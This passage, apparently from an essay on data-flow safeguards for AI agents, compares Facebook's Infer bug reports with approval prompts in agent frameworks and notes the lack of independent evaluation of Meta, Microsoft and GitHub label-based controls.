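In a related case, Facebook measured how programmers respond to repeated bug reports. Its analyser Infer first ran overnight, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to developers. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives. When the team had Infer comment on each change during code review instead, developers fixed over 70% of the issues, even though the analysis and the rate of false positives were the same. Developers explained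 that the overnight reports interrupted other work and often concerned code that was not theirs.

The comparison suggests that people pay more attention to a question about what they are doing at that moment. An approval request during check-in is such a question if it specifies the date of birth and the recipient. Agent Framework's requests show the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft lists their lack of detail as a limitation.

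A developer who ignored Infer left a bug in place, whereas a user who ignores an approval request cannot finish her errand. Her easiest response is therefore to click "yes", which may release her data. A planner that takes the policy into account, such as Prudentia, can request approval less often, but a study of real users would have to test whether that leads to better answers.

### Evidence from outside the companies

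Most accounts of these deployments come from the organisations that built them. Meta reports how many flows Policy Zones checks, but not how many forbidden flows it misses. Microsoft's post on the agent prototypes gives no performance figures, and the AgentDojo results come from research versions of FIDES. None of these accounts cites an independent evaluation or describes a leak that got past the labels. The lack of reported leaks is weak evidence that the agent tools are safe, because they are new and users have to switch them on.

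The published problems are more ordinary. GitHub's release notes for its workflow gateway describe a fix to the trust level of automated accounts that an administrator had marked as trusted. The same release fixed notices that had confused secrecy violations with integrity violations. Neither fix shows that private data escaped, but the first shows that a gateway can apply a policy correctly to the wrong label.
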